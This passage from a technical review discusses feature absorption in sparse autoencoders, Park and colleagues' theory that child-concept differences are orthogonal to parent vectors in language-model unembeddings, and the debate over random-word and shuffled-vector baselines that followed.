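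The effect on steering is uneven. Setting latent 6510 to zero on "short" does nothing, because it is already zero and latent 1085 still supplies the S direction. Adding the S direction to another word should still work, because a parent's latent can keep the correct decoder direction even when its encoder has gaps, as it did in the artificial data.

Chanin and colleagues combined these operations. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and the latent for a random new letter to its average strength on words starting with that letter. In the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this often moved the model's answer to the new letter, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this unevenness, because the old letter would remain represented in the absorbed words, but a poorly aligned latent for either letter could also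 produce it. The edits worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, which fits the higher absorption rates in the wider dictionaries.

Absorption doesn't damage the activation. The dictionary can still rebuild it, a probe can still find the S direction in it, and later layers can still use that direction. Someone who only wants to detect S-words may be better off with a probe. A dictionary is useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for, but then there is no labelled list to expose the gaps that absorption leaves.

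### Beyond spelling

Most measurements of absorption still use first letters, including those of recent dictionaries such as *Tree SAE*, and their results may not carry over to concepts like "animal". Every token has exactly one first letter, which has little to do with the token's meaning and rarely matters except when someone asks about spelling. Being an animal affects what a dog can plausibly do in a sentence and comes with many related properties, such as being alive. A model could easily keep spelling as a separate attribute while mixing "animal" into everything it represents about dogs.

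Researchers have begun to study semantic hierarchies, but few of their results measure the same thing. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the first-letter score to families of concepts in GPT-2, a much older model. *HiPACE* also uses semantic word families, which Zhang and colleagues took from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but it doesn't count missed firings.

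Peng and colleagues' results on places and species come closer, since they test how well a single latent detects each level of a real hierarchy in text. They also searched their largest dictionary for Google's Gemini model, one of the two embedding models, and found 114,762 pairs in which one latent behaves like the parent of another. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. General latents can evidently keep firing on specific cases, at least in a large dictionary for whole texts. But the search relied on correlations between latents, so it would tend to miss a parent that had stopped firing on one of its children.

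Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for absorption directly in dictionaries trained on three models' representations of images, including those of Gemma 4 E2B, a much newer model than Gemma 2. They treated one latent as the parent of another if it usually fired when the other did. This produced sensible groups, including a "birds" latent with chickens below it, and roosters, hens and eggs below those.

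Even among these linked pairs, the parent in an ordinary SAE was often weaker than the child, and the two strengths were poorly correlated. The researchers had expected strong evidence for a child, such as a tennis racket, to come with strong evidence for its parent, tennis. They call this mismatch soft absorption and interpret it as strong children suppressing their parents. They acknowledge that a weak correlation can have other causes, since an image may show an egg clearly but give little sign of which bird laid it. Their method also can't count complete gaps like the one for "short", because it links a parent to a child only if the two sometimes fire together.

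Grandien and colleagues found similar patterns for all three models and concluded that the problem comes from SAE training, not from the representations. The sparsity argument supports them, but the comparison alone is weak evidence, because three models that all bundled general and specific concepts would also produce similar patterns. Their CLIP example shows how much the model can matter. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and its dictionary put swimming pools and billiards tables under a single parent, probably because both are called "pool". That parent reflects a real regularity in the activations, but most people wouldn't put it in a taxonomy.

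### From the dictionary to the model

The "short" experiment provides some evidence about how Gemma 2 2B stores first letters. In the imaginary model with bundled storage, each detector needed the general and specific parts together. If the letter S for "short" came from such a detector, removing the word-specific part of latent 1085 should have damaged the spelling answer. Removing it had no significant effect, which suggests that later layers can use the S direction without the word-specific part.

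This inference assumes that the S component was still in the activation when the researchers removed the other part. The word's identity may also have survived in other latents, or in the dictionary's reconstruction error, which the researchers left in place, in which case a bundled detector could have kept working. Calculating the absorption rate doesn't involve repeating the projection step for each word, so this evidence comes from one word at one layer. The missing half of the experiment is to remove only the S component and check that the model still treats the word as "short", perhaps by asking the model for the word's opposite.

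The probe offers broader support because it also worked on words outside its training set, which counts against the summary-only view. But a vocabulary contains many near-duplicates, such as "short", "Short" and "shorts", and a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set. The probe can then succeed by matching the test word to its near-duplicate. A stricter test would keep all variants of a word on the same side of the split.

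Good classification with latents is even weaker evidence of a general feature. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that latents best identify grammatical categories with a small, fixed set of words, and that these categories need fewer latents. According to the paper, latents for individual word forms would be enough to produce this result, without any general representation of the category. The same could happen with a semantic family that has only a few common members. "Starts with S" is a better test in this respect because it covers so many words.

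Even a dictionary with no gaps would leave some of the question open. Suppose the true activation is p + c, where p is the parent's direction and c is the child's own part, perpendicular to p and equally long. A dictionary with the directions p and c can rebuild this activation, but so can one with p and c − p, as 2p + (c − p). Peng and colleagues show that whenever a child implies its parent, one can subtract any amount of the parent's direction from the child's and make up for it by firing the parent's latent more strongly. Both latents still fire on exactly the right inputs. Correct firing therefore doesn't determine the angle between the two directions, which is 90 degrees in the first dictionary and 135 degrees in the second.

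## The theory that hierarchy appears as orthogonality

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) predict that the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is at right angles to the parent's vector. They derive this angle from a requirement on how a model's predictions should change when someone adds a concept's vector to an activation. The requirement that features fire correctly does not determine the angle. Their theory covers only the last step of a language model, where the model turns its final activation into probabilities for the next token.

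### Putting contexts and words in one space

At the final layer, the activation at the last token, λ(x), carries everything the model will use to predict what follows the text x. Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed unembedding vector, γ(y), and the token's logit is the dot product of the two. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

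The sum runs over every token y′, so it is the same for each token and cancels in the odds of one token against another. The log-odds of "dog" against "cat" are λ(x)·(γ(dog) − γ(cat)). Adding a vector v to the activation changes these log-odds by v·(γ(dog) − γ(cat)), whatever the text.

The predictions leave the choice of coordinates open. Doubling every unembedding vector and halving every activation would change no probability. More generally, one can pick any invertible matrix A and any new origin γ₀, and replace the two kinds of vector with

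g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

The matrix A cancels in the dot product. Moving the origin changes all the logits for a given text by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. But A does change the angles between vectors, so whether two concepts are orthogonal depends on the choice of A.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) chose the change of coordinates A based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary without the other, as the sex of a person and the language of a text can. They chose A to make the directions of such concepts perpendicular, and they call the dot product in the new coordinates the causal inner product. In these coordinates, a concept also has the same direction for contexts as for words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation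 Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that researchers can therefore build a vector for contexts from unembedding vectors, for example from "queen" minus "king".

In practice they estimate A by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. After whitening, the vectors have the same variance in every direction.

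### What counts as a vector for "animal"

The 2023 definition worked for contrasts with matched pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", but "is an animal" has no such pairs. Park and colleagues instead assign each concept a set of tokens that have the attribute, and they call one concept subordinate to another if its set is contained in the other's. This rule does not depend on meaning, so any selection of animal words is subordinate to "animal", even if it has no sensible name.

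A vector represents "animal" if adding any positive amount of it, in any context, has these effects:

- The next word becomes more likely to be an animal.
- Concepts that can vary freely alongside "animal" keep their probabilities.
- The relative probabilities of the children, such as mammals against birds, stay the same.

The last condition is new. A vector that made mammals more likely relative to birds would mix "animal" with "mammal", so it would be odd to name it after "animal" alone.

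Theorem 4 of the paper shows how strong this condition is. Adding the animal vector can't change the log-odds between the tokens "dog" and "cat", because the contrast between them is subordinate to "animal". The change equals the animal vector's dot product with g(dog) − g(cat), so that dot product must be zero. Every animal token therefore has the same dot product with the animal vector, and by the same argument all the other tokens share a single value too. The animals' value is higher because adding the vector makes animals more likely, and a suitable choice of origin sets the other value to zero.

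So far the vector has only a direction. Let b be the dot product of an animal token with the vector at length 1. Park and colleagues set the length of the concept vector to b, which gives

- ℓ_animal·g(y) = b² if y is an animal token
- ℓ_animal·g(y) = 0 otherwise

Dividing by the squared length turns these values into 1 and 0. Once the vectors have lengths, it makes sense to add and subtract them. The contrast between mammals and birds is the bird vector minus the mammal vector.

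### Why the child difference is perpendicular

Theorem 8 states the main result, hierarchical orthogonality. The child difference is the child's concept vector minus the parent's. If all the concept vectors involved exist, these pairs are perpendicular:

- "animal" and the child difference, "mammal" − "animal"
- "animal" and the contrast between two of its children, "bird" − "mammal"
- the contrast between two parents, "animal" − "plant", and the contrast "bird" − "mammal"
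- successive steps down the hierarchy, "mammal" − "animal" and "dog" − "mammal"

Park and colleagues prove the first result by working out how adding the child difference changes the logits. The logits of mammals change by b² for "mammal" minus b² for "animal", those of other animals fall by b² for "animal", and those of all other words stay the same. The child difference therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals, which is subordinate to "animal". If the animal vector were not perpendicular to this contrast, adding that vector would change the odds of mammals against other animals, which the definition forbids. The second result follows because both child differences are perpendicular to "animal", so the difference between them is too.

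The step from overlap to effect depends on the coordinates. The 2023 paper introduced the causal inner product for concepts that vary freely, and a parent and child don't. Whitening offers a more direct route. If N token vectors are equally spread in every direction around the origin, then any vector v is the average, over the vocabulary, of (v·g(y)) g(y). For a concept with n members, the dot products are b² for the members and zero for the rest, so

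ℓ_w = (n b²/N) × (average of the members' vectors)

Taking the dot product of both sides with ℓ_w gives b² = N/n, so the concept vector is exactly the average of its members' vectors. Every mammal's vector has a dot product of b² with the animal vector, where b is the length of the animal vector, so their average, the mammal vector, does too. The animal vector's dot product with itself is also b², so the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is orthogonal to the animal vector.

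This derivation is only approximate for a real model, because whitening centres the vectors on the vocabulary's average rather than the origin used in Theorem 4. The only fact about mammals it uses is that they are all animals, so it would work equally well for an arbitrary selection of animal words. This makes it less surprising that Golechha and colleagues report finding such orthogonality "practically everywhere".

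### Animal, mammal and bird in two dimensions

Suppose half of the animal words are mammals and half are birds. Two coordinates are enough to satisfy the theory exactly:

- "animal" = (1, 0)
- "mammal" = (1, 1)
- "bird" = (1, −1)

Let the token "dog" be at (1, 1), "eagle" at (1, −1) and "oak" at (0, 0). The table shows how much adding a vector to the context changes each token's logit.

| Vector added | dog | eagle | oak |
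|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| "mammal" (1, 1) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| "mammal" − "animal" (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "bird" − "mammal" (0, −2) | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If the model began with probabilities of 40% for "dog", 40% for "eagle" and 20% for "oak", adding the animal vector would raise "dog" and "eagle" to about 46% each and reduce "oak" to 8%, leaving the mammal and the bird equally likely.

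In the theory, what a child concept adds to its parent is orthogonal to the parent. In the example, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1), and only that added part is at right angles to "animal". People sometimes summarise the theory by saying that the parent and child concepts are themselves orthogonal, which is wrong. "Animal" and "mammal" have a dot product of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) states the condition correctly and builds an image classifier around it.

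Measurements in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) show the same pattern. The cosine similarity between parent and child averaged about 0.72, while the similarity between the parent and the child's difference from its parent was close to zero. Two siblings' differences from their parent had a similarity of about −0.30. With only two children, as in the example, the differences point in opposite directions, so their similarity is −1. Four children spread evenly around their parent would give −0.33.

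### Categories as shapes

A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} has one vector for each value. Park and colleagues represent the category by the convex hull of these vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The hull is a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or polyhedron, but in any number of dimensions. Any set of concepts has a convex hull, including the paper's example of an unnatural category, {dog, sandwich, running}.

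"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" also proves that the k values of a natural category form a simplex if they exclude one another and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. A simplex with k corners has k − 1 dimensions, so two values form a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. Three values can't lie on a line because, if "bird" were halfway between "mammal" and "fish", moving towards "fish" would also favour birds over mammals. In a triangle, some direction always makes one value more likely without changing the odds between the other two.

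Theorem 8 implies that the triangle for {mammal, bird, fish} is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. The shapes for different levels of the hierarchy therefore lie in perpendicular subspaces, and the vector for "dog" is the "animal" vector plus one perpendicular step to "mammal" and another to "dog". This suggests that the model stores the levels separately, but doesn't prove it.

### The same form as an absorbed decoder

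The concept vector for "mammal" is p + c, where p is the vector for "animal" and c, the child difference, is perpendicular to p. A latent that has absorbed its parent has a decoder direction of the same form, as in the earlier choice between the absorbed dictionary {p, p + c} and the separate dictionary {p, c}.

Comparing decoder directions with these concept vectors can't reveal absorption, and might even give the absorbed dictionary a higher score. Its directions match "animal" and "mammal" perfectly. In the separate dictionary, c has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with "mammal" when p and c are equally long, even though only this dictionary has an animal latent that fires on mammals.

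The theorem does require the child difference to be at 90 degrees to the parent, but fixing the vector for a concept still does not determine which pieces the model combines to make it. The requirement also does not distinguish the two imaginary models from the start of the report, since the general and specific parts were perpendicular in both.

The theory also describes the effect of adding the animal vector to a context, but it does not imply that the model itself adds this vector when it processes text about a dog.

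### Testing the prediction on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a first-generation model that is different from the Gemma 2 2B used in the absorption experiments. It has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents them in 2,048 dimensions. They took the hierarchy from WordNet, which arranges groups of synonyms from general to specific. The word list for a group includes all the words in the groups below it, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses, and capitalized and lowercase versions, and kept only groups with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

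The word lists are somewhat rough. A word is listed as an animal if any of its meanings is an animal, so "crane" is included even though it also names a machine, and the model has only one unembedding vector for both meanings. Some groups have several parents in WordNet, but the researchers used only one of them to calculate the child difference.

To estimate a concept vector, they looked for a direction in which the members have a high average and little spread. This is a version of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating classes:

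direction = Cov(g_w)† E(g_w), rescaled to length 1

E(g_w) is the average of the members' whitened vectors, Cov(g_w) is their covariance and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of an inverse when a matrix may not have one. Because there are usually far fewer words than dimensions, the researchers used a covariance estimate designed for small samples. They then multiplied the direction by the average member's projection onto it. A plain average of the members was a worse estimator and gave much more scattered projections.

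They first tested whether the concept vectors exist by estimating each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projecting the remaining 30% onto it. By Theorem 4, the projections divided by the vector's squared length should be 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. For most noun concepts, these scaled projections averaged close to 1 for the held-out words and close to 0 for random words. The test needs held-out words because the scaling forces the average to be exactly 1 for the words used in the estimate.

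Even this test may be easier to pass than it looks, because the lists contain several forms of each word, and near-duplicates like these also complicated the first-letter probes. The values also scattered visibly around 1, whereas the theorem requires every member to have the same value.

The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between each child difference and its parent's vector. The values were close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as were the similarities between the step from grandparent to parent and the step from parent to child. They found the same for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. The tests also included shuffled vectors and random parents as baselines, but the interpretation of those comparisons is disputed.

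When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's unembedding vectors but didn't whiten them, the child differences were no longer perpendicular to their parents. This fits the theory, which predicts right angles only under the causal inner product. Most work on SAE decoders measures cosine similarity in the model's ordinary coordinates, so it doesn't test the theory directly.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a contrast between two parents, such as "plant" against "animal", to context vectors and measured how the log-odds between words changed. The log-odds between words on opposite sides of the parent contrast shifted substantially, while the log-odds between children hardly moved. As the paper notes, the change is the same for every context. It equals the dot product of the added vector with a difference between two unembedding vectors, so one can calculate it without giving the model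 any text. The experiment confirms the geometry of the output vocabulary, using vectors estimated from the full word lists. Although it resembles an intervention on the model, it does not show how the model processes a sentence.

### Limits of the theorem

The theory depends on the concept vectors existing. Park and colleagues say that exact vectors "are unlikely to be found by gradient descent" and expect the projections of a concept's members to vary around a common value. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) points out that the framework therefore treats any departure from a right angle as noise. Without a stated limit on that noise, it is hard to say how far from zero a cosine similarity must be to count against the theory.

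The number of dimensions also limits how many concepts could have exact vectors. Each exact vector reproduces its concept's word list as a pattern of dot products, and d dimensions allow at most d linearly independent patterns, or 2,048 for Gemma-2B. The exact theory doesn't allow the slight overlaps that superposition relies on, so it can't hold for all the features reported from a large dictionary.

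Park and colleagues also say that they do not address the model's internal structure. Their results rely on the softmax link between contexts and output tokens, and early-layer activations have no such direct link. Without further argument, the theorem doesn't apply to the early and middle layers where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

Three of the same researchers have since questioned whether log-odds are the right thing to measure. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out that constant log-odds between two words do not guarantee constant probabilities, because the other words also contribute to the softmax sum. In the two-dimensional example, adding "bird" − "mammal" leaves the logit of "oak" unchanged but raises the combined probability of "dog" and "eagle" from 80% to about 94%. Editing a contrast between children has therefore changed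 the probability of the parent, even though the two vectors are perpendicular.

They argue that a single flat geometry can't capture how the model's outputs respond, since the relevant directions depend on which words are likely in the current context. Whitening uses one covariance for the whole vocabulary, so they instead use the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's current prediction. In one example, they steered verbs towards the third person in Gemma-3-4B. Ordinary steering temporarily shifted a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while steps based on the new geometry mostly moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". This makes right angles under whitening a weaker guide to what an edit will do, though it does not refute Theorem 8, which concerns an idealised vector.

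### Concepts as combinations of attributes

Park and colleagues define a concept such as "animal" by a list of words, which shows which things are animals but not what makes them animals. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) argues that this definition makes it hard to explain how one concept includes another, or what two concepts have in common.

The alternative defines concepts by attributes such as "can fly" or "hunts". Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and the points beyond the threshold form a half-space, one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. If "bird" requires flying, feathers and eggs, and "bird of prey" also requires hunting, then the region for "bird of prey" lies inside the region for "bird". The meet of two concepts is their combination, which has the attributes of both.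 Their join is the most specific concept that covers both.

Xiong then scores how far a concept A falls under a concept B. Let π_A(m) be A's average projection onto the direction for attribute m, after rescaling each concept's list of projections to length 1. The score is

Inclusion(A, B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that B expresses strongly, and σ is the logistic function, which converts A's projection to a value between 0 and 1. A scores highly if it has the attributes that matter most for B.

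The experiments tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on WordNet concepts for animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had GPT-4o propose them and label each concept. Linear directions recovered these labels with F1 scores between 69.7 and 83.2 (out of 100), and did better for physical things than for events and cognition. The inclusion scores identified parent and child concepts with F1 scores between 57.1 and 77.1. They beat a simpler method based on averages in 14 of 15 cases, all except plants in Mistral-7B.

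The evidence for combining concepts is harder to interpret. By definition, a meet should have every attribute that either concept requires, but Xiong computes it by taking the lower of the two projections for each attribute. If "predator" has a low projection for flying and "bird" a low one for hunting, their meet gets low values for both, although a bird of prey does both. In the published examples, the meet of "horse" and "zebra" includes "pony" and "stallion", which are horses but not zebras.

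The two accounts conflict less than the objection suggests. A concept vector that satisfies Theorem 4 also defines a half-space, because a threshold halfway between 0 and b² separates members from non-members. Xiong's framework could therefore treat "is an animal" as one more attribute with its own direction. Xiong's main experiments compare attribute directions with averages and random directions, not with Park and colleagues' concept vectors, so they don't show which description fits a model better.

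But the attribute account allows for a possibility that the parent-plus-difference form leaves out: a model might have directions for moving, eating and being alive, but none for "animal". The general concept would then be a region defined by those directions together. A dictionary latent for "animal" would summarize attributes that usually occur together, and if it failed to fire on some animals, that would not mean the dictionary had missed a separate "animal" unit in the model. Xiong's directions are probes, though, so they don't show whether the model uses any of these attributes.

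## Whether random concepts give the same orthogonality

Park and colleagues estimated each concept vector from a list of words, and almost any list of words will yield a vector. The right angles they found could therefore come from the method instead of the model. Golechha and colleagues argue that they do, calling the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They were responding to a 2024 workshop version of Park and colleagues' paper, which had few baselines.

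### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained model

The critics ran the original code with its original settings on word lists that they thought should not produce the predicted geometry. One set, generated by ChatGPT, grouped words for emotions under headings such as joy and sadness. Another had five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated items. They plotted the words on a plane defined by two concept vectors, as the original paper had done for animals, and the plots showed similar right angles. The nonsense categories also formed simplices.

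They then replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The animal lists still produced right angles and simplices, even though these vectors could not contain any information about animals.

One reason is that such plots usually show the same words the researchers used to estimate the vectors. Park and colleagues confirm that their own plots of animal words do this. In 2,048 dimensions, a hundred linearly independent word vectors always have some direction on which they all project to the same value, whatever the words mean. A tidy cluster is therefore evidence of a shared concept only if it includes words that weren't used to estimate the vectors.

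The random words ChatGPT generated might not be very random, so one reader repeated the test with tokens drawn from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but their points lay closer to the centre than those for animals. The size of a simplex may therefore be informative, even though its shape alone is not.

### Two arguments from high dimensions

The first argument concerns whitening. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is the average of a, b and c. Its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so "lant" − "blegg" is perpendicular to "blegg". The theorem's prediction holds for two invented words. (One write-up of this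 example adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives a dot product of −2, but the lengths that Park and colleagues give their concept vectors require the average.)

Gemma-2B doesn't meet the condition, because it has far more tokens than dimensions. For such models, Golechha and colleagues rely on random vectors being nearly perpendicular in many dimensions. In n dimensions, the cosine similarities between random vectors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.022 for Gemma-2B. Invented hierarchies should then satisfy the theorem up to errors of about that size.

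This version assumes that the words on a list behave like random vectors. Whitening doesn't guarantee this, because it constrains an average over the whole vocabulary. A hundred animal words could still have cosine similarities of 0.5 with one another, because their pairs are such a small share of the total. The argument therefore explains right angles between unrelated words, but not necessarily between animal words.

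The second argument, about simplices, requires only that the vectors be in general position, meaning that they don't happen to line up, so it works even if they don't mean anything. Three random vectors, for example, almost never lie on a line, so they form a triangle. When there are fewer points than dimensions, their convex hull has no volume in the full space, so another random vector has no chance of landing inside it. Even with more points than dimensions, a random vector is unlikely to land inside unless the number of points is extremely large.

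The proof that natural categories form simplices can still be correct, but observing a simplex doesn't show that a category is natural. The workshop version of the paper presented simplices as one of its main findings. The conference version emphasises polytopes, which are even weaker evidence because every category has one by definition. Kiho Park, the paper's first author, points to a more demanding prediction, that the words in each category should gather near its corner of the shape. The words do this in the paper's pictures, with some scatter, but they are the same words used in the estimate.

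### Right angles without a general feature

The simplest hierarchy with no general feature has k child vectors, e₁ to e_k, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. Let the parent be their average:

p = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)/k

Each child has a dot product of 1/k with the parent. The parent's dot product with itself is k × (1/k²), which is also 1/k. Therefore

(eᵢ − p)·p = 1/k − 1/k = 0

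The child difference is exactly perpendicular to the parent. The cosine similarity between child and parent is 1/√k, as in the calculation at the start of the report. For two siblings,

(eᵢ − p)·(eⱼ − p) = 0 − 1/k − 1/k + 1/k = −1/k

Each of these differences has a squared length of 1 − 1/k, so the cosine similarity between them is −1/(k − 1).

Now suppose the children do share something, so that every pair of siblings has cosine similarity ρ. The same calculation gives a child-parent cosine of √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k) and leaves the other two results unchanged.

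| Children (k) | Sibling cosine (ρ) | Child difference and parent | Child and parent | Two siblings' differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.79 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | −0.11 |

In the first row, the four children have nothing in common, and the "general concept" is only their average. The angle is also 90° in the second row, where the children share a large component. So when the parent is an average of equally similar children, the angle between the parent and a child difference doesn't show whether the children share anything. The similarity between siblings does, and so does the similarity between child and parent if it is compared with 1/√k instead of zero.

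Four unrelated children and their average would therefore reproduce the right angle and the negative similarity between siblings' differences that *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* reports, but not its child-parent similarity of 0.72.

### Park's reply on joy and sadness

The critics' most striking example was a plot that seemed to show "sadness" at right angles to "sadness" − "joy". Park replied that the plot contained no estimate of "joy", because its plane was defined by the vectors for "sadness" and for emotions in general. Using the critics' own word lists, Park found a cosine similarity of 0.2246 between "sadness" and "joy", and of 0.6818 between "sadness" and "sadness" − "joy". The second value corresponds to an angle of about 47 degrees, so the right angle in the plot's caption was a mistake.

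The theory didn't predict a right angle there, since joy is not a kind of sadness. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0 and 0.71, so Park's figures are fairly close to those for unrelated concepts. But 0.2246 is about ten times the 0.022 expected from chance, which suggests the two vectors share something, perhaps a component for emotion.

Golechha and colleagues also argued that opposites should have negatively correlated vectors, and that a transformation that makes them look perpendicular would prevent people from steering a model both ways. Park and colleagues answered that some contexts make words for both joy and sadness more likely, so there is no reason to expect a negative correlation. This answer fits the theory. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "mammal" at (1, 1) and "bird" at (1, −1) are perpendicular, although the vectors they add to "animal" point in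 opposite directions. Adding "joy" − "sadness" would steer a model from sadness towards joy, and subtracting it would steer the other way.

Park accepted the broader complaint that the original experiments lacked baselines. The second version of the paper added several.

### Random parents and shuffled vectors

The first new baseline replaces a child concept's real parent with a random concept. If everything in a high-dimensional space were perpendicular to everything else, the difference between the child and this false parent should be perpendicular to the false parent. Park and colleagues instead found cosine similarities far from zero.

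This rules out the crudest form of the objection, but any pair of unrelated vectors would pass the same test. If c and r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between c − r and r is −0.71. The baseline therefore shows that the real parent is special in some way, but not that its meaning makes it special.

Shuffling is a better control. Park and colleagues kept the word lists but randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "diamond". This preserves the collection of vectors, the number of dimensions and the effect of whitening, but removes any connection between a word's vector and its meaning. The child differences were still nearly perpendicular to their parents.

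The cause is set inclusion, meaning that every word on the child's list is also on the parent's. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a child concept {dog, sandwich, running} whose parent also contains France, scientist and diamond. Suppose that the parent's list has N words and the child's has m of them, that all the word vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and that each concept vector is the average of its words. Each of the child's words contributes (1/m) × (1/N) to the dot product between child and parent, so

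child·parent = m × (1/m) × (1/N) = 1/N

The parent's dot product with itself is also 1/N, so the child difference is perpendicular to the parent for any m. The average of k unrelated children is the case where m = 1. Park and colleagues use random vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, and the same result holds with high probability.

Set inclusion explains the critics' examples better than high dimensionality alone does. The nonsense categories were subsets of a larger nonsense list, and the animal lists were still nested when the critics gave the words untrained vectors.

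### Breaking set inclusion

To test whether anything else contributed, Park and colleagues estimated every concept again from a random 70% of its words, drawn independently for each concept, so some of the words used for "mammal" were missing from the sample for "animal". The table compares the child difference with the parent in each test.

| Vectors | Words used | Cosine with parent |
|---|---|---|
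| Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real, with a random parent | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | Separate 70% samples | Clearly below 0 |

The steps from grandparent to parent and from parent to child followed the same pattern. Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality of real concepts reflects their meaning, and note that a cosine of −0.2 is "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions. Its magnitude is about nine times the chance deviation of 0.022.

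But random words should give roughly that value. With perpendicular word vectors, the dot product between child and parent is still 1/N on average, because the effects of the missing words and the smaller samples cancel out. The parent averages fewer words, so its dot product with itself rises to 1/(0.7N), about 1.43/N. The child difference therefore points slightly away from the parent. The cosine is about −0.16 if the child has a quarter of the parent's words, and −0.24 if it has half.

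This shift can be small for real concepts whose words share a component. When "horse" is missing from the animal sample, "eagle" and "trout" still contribute the component that animal words share. Suppose a parent has 100 words, a child has 25 of them, and one shared component gives any two of the parent's words a cosine similarity of 0.33. The expected value then moves from −0.16 to about −0.03. On this reading, the surviving right angle mainly shows that different samples of animal words produce similar animal vectors.

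The test on held-out words described earlier shows this more directly. When Park and colleagues repeated it with shuffled vectors, the scaled projections of the held-out words fell from about 1 to about 0. A vector made from an arbitrary list of words fits those words but not new ones.

The repeated word forms mentioned earlier weaken both tests. If a word has four forms, such as "dog", "Dog", "dogs" and "Dogs", a 70% sample will miss all four less than 1% of the time. So if their vectors are nearly the same, taking separate samples hardly breaks set inclusion for real words. The samples differ much only after shuffling, which scatters the four forms. If the forms had identical vectors and different animals had nothing in common, the expected −0.16 would shrink to about −0.05. A fairer control would move all the forms of a word together when shuffling and keep them in the same sample.

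The similarity between sibling concepts avoids this problem. "Dog" and "dogs" are both on the list for mammals, so their resemblance can't make "mammal" similar to "bird". Park and colleagues found that real siblings had similar vectors, and that similarity across the noun hierarchy followed distance in WordNet. After shuffling, children remained similar to their parents because each parent's list still contained its children's words, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. A component common to all English nouns might make every pair of lists somewhat similar, but it wouldn't explain why concepts closer in the hierarchy are more alike.

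### Which claims survive

The critics are right that neither a right angle between a parent and a child difference nor a simplex of categories is evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy, since nonsense lists produce both. But their claim that the results are trivial goes too far if it includes the results for held-out words and the similarity between siblings, because both disappeared under shuffling.

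Theorem 8 is unaffected, because it is conditional on exact concept vectors existing. Park and colleagues' experiments also support the existence of approximate ones, subject to the problem of repeated word forms. Their treatment of the right angle as a separate finding about meaning is less well supported. Real words could have failed to produce a right angle. If mammals had larger projections onto the animal vector than birds did, for example, the mammal difference would have pointed partly along that vector. But the estimation method favours directions on which a concept's words have similar projections, which makes such a failure less likely.

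The exchange narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. After corresponding with Park and colleagues, the critics called the new shuffling controls much better but remained concerned about steering. At ICLR in April 2025, Golechha and colleagues still presented their work as undermining the paper's conclusions, and Park and colleagues still listed the geometry of hierarchical relations among their contributions.

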